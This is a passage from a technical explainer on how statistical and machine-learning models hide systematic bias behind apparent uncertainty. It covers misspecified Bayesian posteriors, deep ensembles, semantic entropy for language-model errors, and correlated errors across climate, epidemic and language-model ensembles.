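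Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions on the prior and the complexity of the model, the posterior concentrates near whichever distribution in the model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For the pond with two species of fish, the nearest bell curve is the one the owner already fitted. Weighing more fish from similar ponds would concentrate a Bayesian model's posterior more tightly around that curve, and the model would still predict large fish that do not exist.

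Berk proved an early version of this result in the 1960s, and statisticians are still extending it. Wang and Blei showed in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that a popular fast approximation to Bayesian updating centres on the same nearest answer. Brunel (2026) describes the posterior's eventual shape for a class of models in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, without the usual smoothness assumptions.

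The width of the posterior can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider a model that wrongly assumes the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the model's 95 percent interval for the mean is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only 67 percent of the time, however much data there is. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and contains the true mean over 99.9 percent of the time.

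Statisticians can correct the interval's width with the sandwich formula, which accounts for how much the data really vary. But the corrected interval is still for the nearest answer in the model. If that answer is wrong, the interval will still close in on it as the data accumulate.

Some false assumptions do not bias the answer that people care about. In the example with the wrong noise level, the interval is centred correctly and only its width is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show that a Bayesian model can find the correct curve through a set of points while wrongly assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives a comparable result for models of grouped data, where the posterior closes in on the true parameters but its intervals may not have the stated coverage.

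A posterior does not always settle on one answer. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumptions do not guarantee that it will. One difficulty arises when two hypotheses are equally near the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40 percent or 60 percent of the time. Then 55 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of 58 to 1 in favour of 60 percent, while 45 heads gives the same odds in favour of 40. Both results are ordinary for a fair coin. The model can therefore be very confident in either wrong answer, and further tosses may switch its confidence to the other.

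### Can a model hedge against errors nobody has found?

A forecaster who suspects an unknown bias can hedge by making the forecast less confident. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it rains on 90 percent of days and a 20 percent chance that it rains on only 10 percent. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 percent. Its expected loss is 0.83 bits a day, compared with 0.98 for the original 90 percent forecast, so hedging is worthwhile if the 80 and 20 percent are about right. If the original forecast was correct, hedging increases the expected loss by about 0.12 bits a day. A forecast of 50 percent has a loss of exactly 1 bit a day however often it rains, but it is useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

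The same can be done with a bell curve. If the real spread is s and the forecast's centre is off by b, the expected log loss of a forecast with standard deviation w is, apart from a constant and in natural units,

ln w + (s² + b²)/(2w²)

This is smallest when w² = s² + b². For scale B, that gives w = 3.04 kg, the same value as the rule for reporting an uncorrected offset. But the owner needs an estimate of b to choose w. In Meng's voting example, the pollster would have to make the usual interval about 76 times as wide, and could not work out that number from the 2.3 million answers.

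Past errors are one possible guide. Meng suggests using the correlations found in the 2016 election to form a prior for the next election, which assumes that people's reasons for not answering surveys stay much the same. Meteorologists have a simpler safeguard, the climatological forecast. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on July 4, this might be a smoothed version of the temperatures on that date in earlier years. According to Gneiting and Raftery, such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. They stay calibrated only while the climate remains similar to the one in the record.

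A wide forecast can be an honest way to allow for unknown systematic error. But the extra width reflects a judgement that someone made before calculating the spread, so the calculation reproduces that judgement without testing it.

### Does it help that spread often correlates with error?

In many applications, predictions with a wider spread tend to have larger errors, so spread is useful for ranking predictions, for example to decide which ones a person should check first. But spread can correlate strongly with error even when the predictions have a large bias.

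Three groups of predictions with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, all with a bias of 3, would have mean squared errors of 10, 13 and 18. Each mean squared error is the group's variance (1, 4 or 9) plus the squared bias, 9, so variance and mean squared error are perfectly correlated. Yet the root-mean-square error in the first group is about 3.2, more than three times its standard deviation.

The ranking works here because the bias is the same in every group. It could fail completely if the most tightly clustered predictions had the largest bias. To rely on the correlation, a modeller therefore needs cases with known outcomes and must assume that new cases will behave like them.

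Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, give an example using a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve to data and draws a band of uncertainty around it. They gave it data at both ends of a range but none in the middle, and in that gap the true curve lay well outside the band. When they added five more points, the band shrank to almost nothing across the whole range, and it did not show how far off the earlier band had been.

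Their remedy is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors, partly from its spread. In the illustration, this gave more reasonable estimates of uncertainty. The two-worlds argument does not apply to this method, because it uses observed outcomes as well as predictions. (How well spread predicts error in neural networks is a question for experiments.)

Bias can also enter the spread as apparent noise. Many models estimate noise from their residuals, the gaps between their predictions and the data. Suppose the real noise in some region has a standard deviation of 1, but a straight line fitted to a curve runs 2 units too low there. The average squared residual is then 1 + 4 = 5, so a model that estimates noise region by region will estimate a variance of about 5 instead of 1. The total spread may be about right, but as *Position* argues, the model counts the bias as aleatoric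 uncertainty, which people usually consider irreducible, even though a better curve would remove most of the bias.

A systematic error affects entropy and spread only when it shows up in the residuals. If a rain gauge stands under a leaking gutter, it records too much rain, but the forecasts may still match its records closely, and the residuals will then be small.

### Do richer sets of hypotheses turn bias into spread?

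Adding hypotheses can help a great deal. The owner of scale B could replace the assumption that the scale is right on average with a model in which

reading = weight + offset + noise

Say the owner has no prior view of the weight, but gives the offset a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 kg. After 100 readings that average 73 kg, the model's estimate of the weight is 73 kg with a standard deviation of about 4 kg. The true weight of 70 kg is well within that range. If the model left out the offset, the standard deviation would be 0.05 kg, and the true weight would be 60 standard deviations from the estimate.

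More readings would not narrow the new estimate, because they cannot separate the weight from the offset. This correctly removes the false certainty that more data had produced. But the 4 kg is only the owner's prior. If the owner had trusted the scale more and used 0.5 kg, the estimate would have had a standard deviation of about 0.5 kg, and the true weight would have been about 6 standard deviations away.

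In other cases, the data can distinguish between the new hypotheses. If someone adds "50 percent heads" to the coin model, the tosses will eventually favour it, and the bias disappears. Puy and colleagues' irrigation model falls between these two kinds of case. Letting the computer choose between two equations made a hidden choice visible as spread, but both equations could still be wrong.

*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) describes the drawbacks and limits of this strategy. A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include one close to the truth, but the best one is harder to find, so variance rises as bias falls. The new set also has to contain the old one. Replacing the coin model's two hypotheses with ten between 70 and 95 percent would give a larger set, but every hypothesis in it would be further from the truth than 60 percent.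 If the truth is outside the set, the model cannot reach it even with infinite data.

Kato and colleagues note that ensembles have the same limit when all their members belong to one class of model. Running the early ozone models with a wide range of values for every reaction rate would not have added the reactions they lacked. Models of different kinds may still share an omission, because a modeller can only add hypotheses that someone has thought of.

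## Do the measures used in machine learning escape the problem?

The measures used in machine learning mostly do not escape the problem, because the most common ones measure spread. Some methods do better because they compare predictions with known outcomes, although they can mislabel the error.

### How a deep ensemble divides its uncertainty

A popular method is the deep ensemble, a group of neural networks with the same design and the same training data. The networks differ only in their random starting values and in the order of the training examples. When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance, which is its estimate of the noise. The variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

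total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks predict temperatures of 19, 20 and 21 °C, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric estimate is 4 and the epistemic estimate is about 0.67, whether the true average temperature is 20 °C or 26 °C.

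For predictions about categories, such as rain or no rain, researchers usually use the entropy formula from Depeweg and colleagues. Its epistemic part, known as mutual information, equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each network's forecast to the averaged forecast. It therefore measures how much the networks' forecasts differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth.

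### Bias that looks like noise

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman tested deep ensembles on data that they generated themselves, so they knew the true curve everywhere. For an input x between 0 and 1, the output was

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

where the noise had a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4 there is very little noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full waves, and only about 18 percent of the data fall there. Above 0.4 the curve slopes gently down from about 0.9 to 0.1, while the standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.16 to 1.

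A good measure would show low aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the only real difficulty is finding the curve. But regularisation kept the ensemble's ten networks from following the waves, and they all made similar errors. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate was far too high in this region, and its epistemic estimate was low.

The aleatoric estimate was too high because of the way the networks learn. If a network predicts a mean f and a variance v, its training penalty for an outcome y is

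(y − f)² / (2v) + ½ ln v

Over many outcomes at the same x, the squared error (y − f)² averages the noise variance plus the squared bias. If this average is R, the expected penalty is R/(2v) + ½ ln v, which is smallest when v = R. So the network learns to output

v = noise variance + bias²

The same effect appeared in the earlier example, where fitting a straight line to a curve gave an estimated noise variance of 5 instead of 1. Training on labelled data widens the ensemble's error bars to allow for the bias, so they may serve fairly well for someone who needs only the total variance. The harm comes from relying on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer who collects new data wherever epistemic uncertainty is high would skip the left side of the curve, because the uncertainty there is classed as aleatoric, which more data is not supposed to reduce.

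The researchers also measured the bias of eight methods by training them on many datasets from the same source. With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147. Its average squared bias was therefore at least 0.147² ≈ 0.022, about three times its epistemic variance of 0.007. With 500 points, both were smaller, but the squared bias was still at least 0.010, more than twice the epistemic variance of 0.004.

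Comparing epistemic variance across methods gave no better guide to the bias. With 100 points, evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty, had the largest bias (0.269) but the smallest epistemic variance (0.003). Two Bayesian methods had much larger epistemic variances (2.1 and 4.2) but smaller biases (0.18 and 0.13).

### Variance that one dataset cannot show

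*Position* also argues that most methods do not even capture all of the variance. A deep ensemble shows how much predictions depend on the random details of training. But its networks all learn from one dataset, so it cannot show how much the predictions would change with another dataset from the same source.

To measure both kinds of variation, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, about six times the deep ensemble's estimate. With 500 points it was 0.013, about three times the estimate. A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each network on a random resample of the one available dataset, gave estimates no higher than the deep ensemble's.

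According to the paper, every method's epistemic estimate falls below the variance across the 200 networks, but its table has exceptions, most obviously the two Bayesian methods with very large variances. The narrower claim, that different methods capture different parts of the variance, seems well supported. The researchers also report the same problems on a large real dataset, which they split into 100 parts to train five networks on each.

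Capturing all the variance would not solve the first problem. The 200 networks together were still badly wrong on the left side of the curve, and their variance shrank as the datasets grew.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman also consider other ways to represent uncertainty. One is to measure how far a new case is from the training data. This can identify unfamiliar cases, but it does not account for systematic bias. Another is to replace a single probability with a set of them, called a credal set, such as every chance of rain from 40 to 90 percent. Credal sets can express ignorance more fully, but they are harder to compute and not yet well established in practice.

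Conformal prediction, a third approach, uses errors on cases with known outcomes to set the width of an interval. Suppose the owner of bathroom scale B, which reads 3 kg too high on average, tests it with many known weights. About 90 percent of the readings will be within 3.6 kg of the true weight, so the owner can report a new reading of 73 kg as 73 ± 3.6 kg. This interval contains the true weight of 70 kg. The method works with any model, but new cases must resemble the test cases. *Position* treats conformal prediction as complementary because it does not divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

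### Training a second model to predict errors

The second model that Lahlou and colleagues trained to predict errors is part of a method called Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, or DEUP, an early attempt to include bias in epistemic uncertainty. Its estimate is

epistemic uncertainty = predicted error − estimated noise

For the straight line fitted to a curve, this gives 5 − 1 = 4, the squared bias.

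This requires cases with known outcomes that the first model did not train on, because its errors on the training data are usually too small. It also requires a separate estimate of the noise, for example from repeating a measurement under the same conditions. A deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate would not work because it already includes the bias, so the subtraction would give 5 − 5 = 0. When no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted error as an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

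The method is more complicated when a model repeatedly chooses new data and retrains. A model's error at a point usually shrinks once that point joins the training data, so records of past errors go out of date. The researchers therefore record the error at each new point before training on it. They also give the second model extra information, such as the density of training data near the point and the first model's variance. In their tests, the second model was unreliable without such information.

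A model's own estimate of its loss is the entropy of its forecast. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) proved that a second model can predict the loss better than this estimate if and only if the first model's forecasts are not multicalibrated. Forecasts are multicalibrated if their probabilities match the observed frequencies within many identifiable subgroups as well as overall.

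For example, suppose it rains on 90 percent of days in a region's hills and 50 percent of days in its valleys, and a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain every day in both. If half of the forecasts are for each area, the forecaster is right on average. The entropy of each forecast is 0.88 bits, which is also the average loss. But the loss averages 0.64 bits in the hills and 1.13 bits in the valleys. A second model that is given the location can predict this difference, and its success shows that the forecasts are wrong in both places.

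Gollakota and colleagues conclude that useful loss prediction and checking for multicalibration are equally hard. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies their result to systems that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. Loss prediction and multicalibration checks both depend on recorded outcomes, so neither would reveal the leaking gutter above the rain gauge.

### When a shared flaw causes disagreement

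A systematic flaw in the training data sometimes makes an ensemble's predictions spread out. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) studied shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right label in training but not elsewhere. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

The researchers took images of handwritten digits from 1 to 9 and sorted them into three classes. In some versions of the data, they gave each class its own colour and applied it to 50, 95 or 100 percent of the images. In others, they coloured only one pixel. They then trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on images of zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

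When colour marked the class in 95 or 100 percent of the training images, the networks tended to make very confident but conflicting predictions. The epistemic estimate for three networks reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, when each is certain of a different class. The ensembles came close to this maximum. Networks trained without shortcuts rarely disagreed completely about the zeros, although these images were just as unfamiliar to them.

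The disagreement was therefore a useful but unreliable warning. The published plots cover only the least confident fifth of predictions. When every training image had a coloured pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that if all the networks learn the same shortcut, they may not disagree, and the epistemic estimate will then be low even though they are all wrong.

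### Wrong answers that a language model repeats

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose each word partly at random. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used this variation to find errors. The method samples about ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. If all ten answers mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, the entropy is zero. If six mean one thing and four another, the entropy is 0.97 bits.

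The researchers tested the method using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Ranking answers at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking them perfectly gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that also counted differences in wording.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. When they asked a model about a cancer drug's target, for example, it sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a different one. They state that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", such as when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data.

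In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

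The researchers then tested several ways to detect errors in four models. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
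| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the samples have the same meaning, their entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative because those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though they do not depend on variation between samples. The probe, a small network that reads the language model's internal activity, did best. But it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, information that the other methods lacked.

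*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Repeated errors can also come from missing information. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause may wrongly extend this duty to similar names that are not on the list.

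In their main test, Wu and Xiao wrote vocabularies for an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group, giving some ordinary words new meanings. They then asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions without showing it the definitions. It got 229 wrong, and for 93 of these, all ten further samples gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote of the ten samples still got 142 of the 229 wrong.

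Disagreement between samples (AUROC 0.56) and the model's stated confidence (0.46) did little to identify wrong answers to questions about redefined words. Supplying the correct definitions from outside the model raised accuracy on the 761 questions from 70 to 97 percent. When the model wrote its own definitions without seeing the source, accuracy rose only to 71 percent, because the definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 others wrong.

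The results for real contracts are weaker. The definitions fixed only about half of the errors, and the answer key is uncertain because a model drafted it. When two models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the answer key on only 13, compared with 18 of 20 for the invented vocabularies.

Confidence can still be useful once a model has the missing information. For Jev, another model in the study, confidence scores predicted errors on the invented vocabularies with an AUROC of 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with short explanations based on the definitions. Wu and Xiao caution that the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the higher AUROC may not be due to better calibration. Comparing different models may also help. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that this flags some wrong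 answers that one model gives consistently.

### Measuring bias when the answers are known

The owner of a bathroom scale can separate its bias from its variance by weighing a known weight many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did much the same with language models, giving them the same question, usually one with a known correct answer, at least 30 times.

They focus mainly on error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. For bathroom scale A, whose readings are right on average, this share is 100 percent. For scale B it is 0.25/9.25, or about 3 percent.

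In a direct test of averaging, researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, and the bias did not change.

The researchers also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the share fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

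Critics accept much of the data but dispute this conclusion. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share does not measure the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it is nearly always right, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

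In replies to RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. Their revised blog post now describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". But they defended their paper's main findings, especially the link between longer tasks and a larger share of variance.

That link has another possible explanation. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as the cause by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices seem plausible than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

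The most important limit for studying hidden errors is that measuring bias requires correct answers. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer choices from a set of safety questions, they could still measure how much the responses varied but had no clear way to measure bias. They also note that a model's training objective may differ from what its developers intended. A model that perfectly met the wrong objective would have no error when measured against that objective.

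In a related criticism, Kinne (2026) warns in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model can pass its usual tests while its outputs gradually move away from reality. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting this kind of problem. The accuracy of measured bias depends on the answer key. If the key contains a common misconception, a model that always repeats it will have a measured bias of zero on that question.

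## Does agreement between different models rule out a shared error?

Agreement between separately built models does not rule out a shared error. It would be strong evidence against one if the models' errors were independent, because several models would rarely be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction by chance. But modellers often use the same data, theory and code, and a fault in any of these can bias all their models in the same direction.

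### How shared error narrows the spread

Suppose M models make many predictions, such as tomorrow's temperature in hundreds of cities. Each model's errors average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, which is zero or positive. Split each error into two parts:

error of model i = c + dᵢ

The shared part, c, is the same for every model on a given prediction and has variance rs². The individual part, dᵢ, is independent of everything else and has variance (1 − r)s². The two variances add to s², and any two models' errors share c, so their correlation is r.

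The differences between the models' predictions depend only on the individual parts, because c moves all the predictions together. The expected variance between models is therefore

s²(1 − r)

Averaging the models divides the variance of the individual parts by M and leaves c alone. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

If ten models have s = 10 and r = 0.8, the variance between them is 100 × 0.2 = 20, so they scatter by about 4.5. The mean squared error of their average is 100 × (0.8 + 0.02) = 82, so the average is typically off by about 9. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide 4.5 by √10 and report a standard error of 1.4, less than a sixth of the typical error.

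The table shows what happens at other correlations, again with ten models and s = 10.

| Correlation between errors | Spread between models | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 9.8 |

As the shared part of the error grows, the average gets worse and the models agree more closely, so disagreement between them becomes a weaker warning of error. Adding models hardly helps. At a correlation of r = 0.8, even an unlimited number of them would leave a typical error of 8.9. M correlated models do only as well as M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent ones, which is about 1.2 for the ten models here.

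A constant bias is even harder to detect. If all ten models were also 5 units too high on every prediction, even the correlation between their errors would not reveal it, because correlation depends only on deviations from each model's own average error.

### Why models share errors

The ancestry of climate models is unusually well documented. Research groups around the world submit their results to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and people often average these results as if the models were independent. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component.

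*Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the ancestry of climate models' code. It examined 167 models, 114 of them from CMIP, according to the science magazine Eos, and sorted them into 12 families. One family, CCM, grew from 3 configurations in the third phase of CMIP to 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022, *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy’*). If every configuration is weighted equally, any fault in that family's common code counts for more each time someone submits a new variant. Giving the families more equal weight removed some of the difference in predicted warming between the fifth and sixth phases.

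Statisticians sometimes remove closely related models from an ensemble before analysing it. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes how researchers thinned a set of 37 models from CMIP's fifth phase. They excluded the ACCESS models, which had borrowed all their major components from other models. They also excluded two American models because another centre's models used the same ocean component.

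Writing models with separate code would not remove every shared error. In the early 1980s, a second team could have written an ozone model from scratch and still left out the reactions on polar cloud particles, because the theory did not yet include them. Tuning is another source of shared error. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) points out that climate modellers put much effort into matching the same past climate, so a good fit to the past is little evidence of a model's ability to predict the future. It concludes that the spread of the ensemble most likely understates the real uncertainty.

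Epidemic forecasters have the same difficulty, and they learn the size of their errors within weeks. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) studied weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases that research groups sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The errors of different models had an average correlation of about 0.60. The dozens of models amounted to a few distinct kinds. Sorting them into three clusters gave an average correlation of 0.82 within a cluster, and sorting them into four gave 0.91.

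Dudley and Eisenberg blame shared data, shared methods and incentives. Most groups relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and only a few used other sources such as wastewater or people's movements. Forecasters tune each model for its own accuracy, which tends to favour models that resemble one another.

The formula for the average gives a rough idea of the cost. With 28 equally good models and independent errors, averaging would cut the typical error by 81 percent. With a correlation of 0.6, it would cut it by only 22 percent. The actual gain was close to the second figure. In 2020 and 2021, the median of 28 models had 87 percent of the error of a naive forecast that simply repeated the latest observation, while the ensemble had 66 percent, about a quarter less. (The match is only suggestive, since these scores come from forecasts of deaths and the correlations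 from forecasts of cases.)

### Can past forecasts show whether the spread is right?

An obvious remedy, which weather centres use routinely, is to compare an ensemble's spread with its errors on past forecasts. In this spread-error check, the average variance between ensemble members should almost equal the mean squared error of the members' average. The ten models above would fail badly, with an average variance of 20 and a mean squared error of 82.

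A second check is the rank histogram. Forecasters sort the members of each forecast from lowest to highest and note where the true value falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible positions, and over many forecasts the true value should fall in each equally often.

An ensemble can pass both checks and still be unreliable. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) showed this with artificial ensembles of 50 members and 100,000 forecasts. The members represent runs of one forecasting system rather than separately built models, but the same algebra applies.

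In one experiment, the true value averaged 0 (normal weather) with a standard deviation of 1. Each member's forecast also averaged 0 but had a standard deviation of 2, so the ensemble exaggerated departures from normal. The researchers set the correlation between members to 0.825 and between each member and the truth to 0.9. The variance between members was then 4 × (1 − 0.825) = 0.70, and the mean squared error of their average was 0.71. These values nearly match, so the ensemble passed the spread-error check. Its rank histogram was also flat.

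The spread of an individual forecast was nevertheless a poor measure of its uncertainty. With these settings, when the members averaged 2 units above or below normal, the truth averaged only about 1.1 units from normal in the same direction. When they averaged close to normal, the truth was typically within 0.15 of their average, although the members scattered by 0.84. The spread was too small for forecasts of unusual weather and too large for forecasts of ordinary weather, and the two errors balanced over all the forecasts.

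Dirkson and Buehner found a similar pattern in a real system, Canada's global ensemble, in its five-day summer temperature forecasts for part of the southeastern United States. After they removed the average bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was nearly flat. But the forecasts varied too much from day to day, and the ensemble overestimated the chance of extreme heat.

The standard checks can also lead forecasters to make the wrong correction. In another artificial case, the members again varied twice as much as the truth, but all the correlations were 0.9. The members' spread was about 0.63 and their average had an error of about 1.0, so a forecaster would normally conclude that the spread was too small. Adding random noise to the members would raise the spread to 1.0 but would not change the error. Halving every member's departure from normal would instead reduce both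 to about 0.32.

To find such faults, the researchers recommend comparing the ensemble with the truth on three points separately: the average, the variance over time, and whether members correlate with the truth as strongly as they do with each other. All three comparisons require a record of outcomes, and people forecasting the climate of 2100 have no such record for the quantity they are forecasting.

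### Does an ensemble measure uncertainty at all?

Some hydrologists argue that a multi-model ensemble cannot measure uncertainty, even partially. They regard it as a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result changes when the assumptions change.

Their argument is about sampling. A pollster can calculate a margin of error from the scatter of answers because the respondents are a random sample from a known population. Nobody has a list of all possible models of a river, or knows how to sample from it so that the spread is systematically related to the uncertainty. An ensemble contains whichever models people happened to build and submit. If one research group collects five similar models and another collects five dissimilar ones, they will report different spreads for the same river, with no reason to treat either spread as the better measure of uncertainty.

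This claim seems right for any quantity that nobody can check, but it is too strong where forecasters can use a long record of past errors to adjust the spread.

The best argument for ensembles is that they make good estimates. For any set of predictions, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions (calculated by dividing by M, the number of members). In the example with ten models, that is 100 − 18 = 82. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the expected squared error of a member picked at random, however strongly the errors are correlated.

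An ensemble is useful because people rarely know in advance which model will be best. The COVID-19 ensemble had 66 percent of the naive forecast's error, barely beating the best single model, which had 67 percent. But anyone who had to choose one model in April 2020 could easily have picked one near the median of 87 percent. The CDC's influenza ensemble did less well, ranking second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022, but using it was still safer than choosing a model at random.

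When models disagree, the gap between their predictions sets a minimum error for at least one of them. If one predicts 2 degrees of warming and another predicts 4, at least one is off by a degree or more. If both predict 3, each could be off by any amount.

### Why model averaging settles on one wrong model

Unlike a simple average, Bayesian model averaging treats the models as competing hypotheses and weights them by their posterior probabilities. As with the coin model that came to favour 60 percent heads, data move the weight towards whichever model is nearest the truth, even when all of them are wrong.

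Suppose the daily temperature at some site averages 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 2. Model A has the average at 22 and model B at 17.5, and both have the right standard deviation. Their biases are +2 and −2.5. Each day's observation adds, on average,

(2.5² − 2²) / (2 × 2²) ≈ 0.28

to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of A. If the models start with equal weights, the typical odds are about 17 to 1 after 10 days and over a million to 1 after 50.

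At the start, the weighted average is 19.75 °C, a quarter of a degree too low. After 50 days, the data have moved it to 22 °C, two degrees too high. The stated uncertainty has also shrunk, because disagreement between the models no longer contributes to it.

Stacking, another method, chooses the weights that make the combined prediction fit observations best. If it minimises squared error, it gives A a weight of about 56 percent and B about 44 percent, for a combined average of 20 °C. This works only because the two models err in opposite directions. If B's average were 23 °C, any weighted average of the two would be at least 2 degrees too high.

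### Correlated errors across language models

Language models allow much larger tests, because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to count how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

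| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies. Two models from companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

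Shared errors matter when one model grades another. A grader that checks answers against its own will mark a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates the dependence between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that err choose one 70 percent of the time and the others 15 percent each. Two models choosing independently would then agree on 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 ≈ 54 percent of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. For a person deciding whether to trust an answer, though, it makes little difference whether two models make the same error because they share training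 data or because the wrong answer is plausible.

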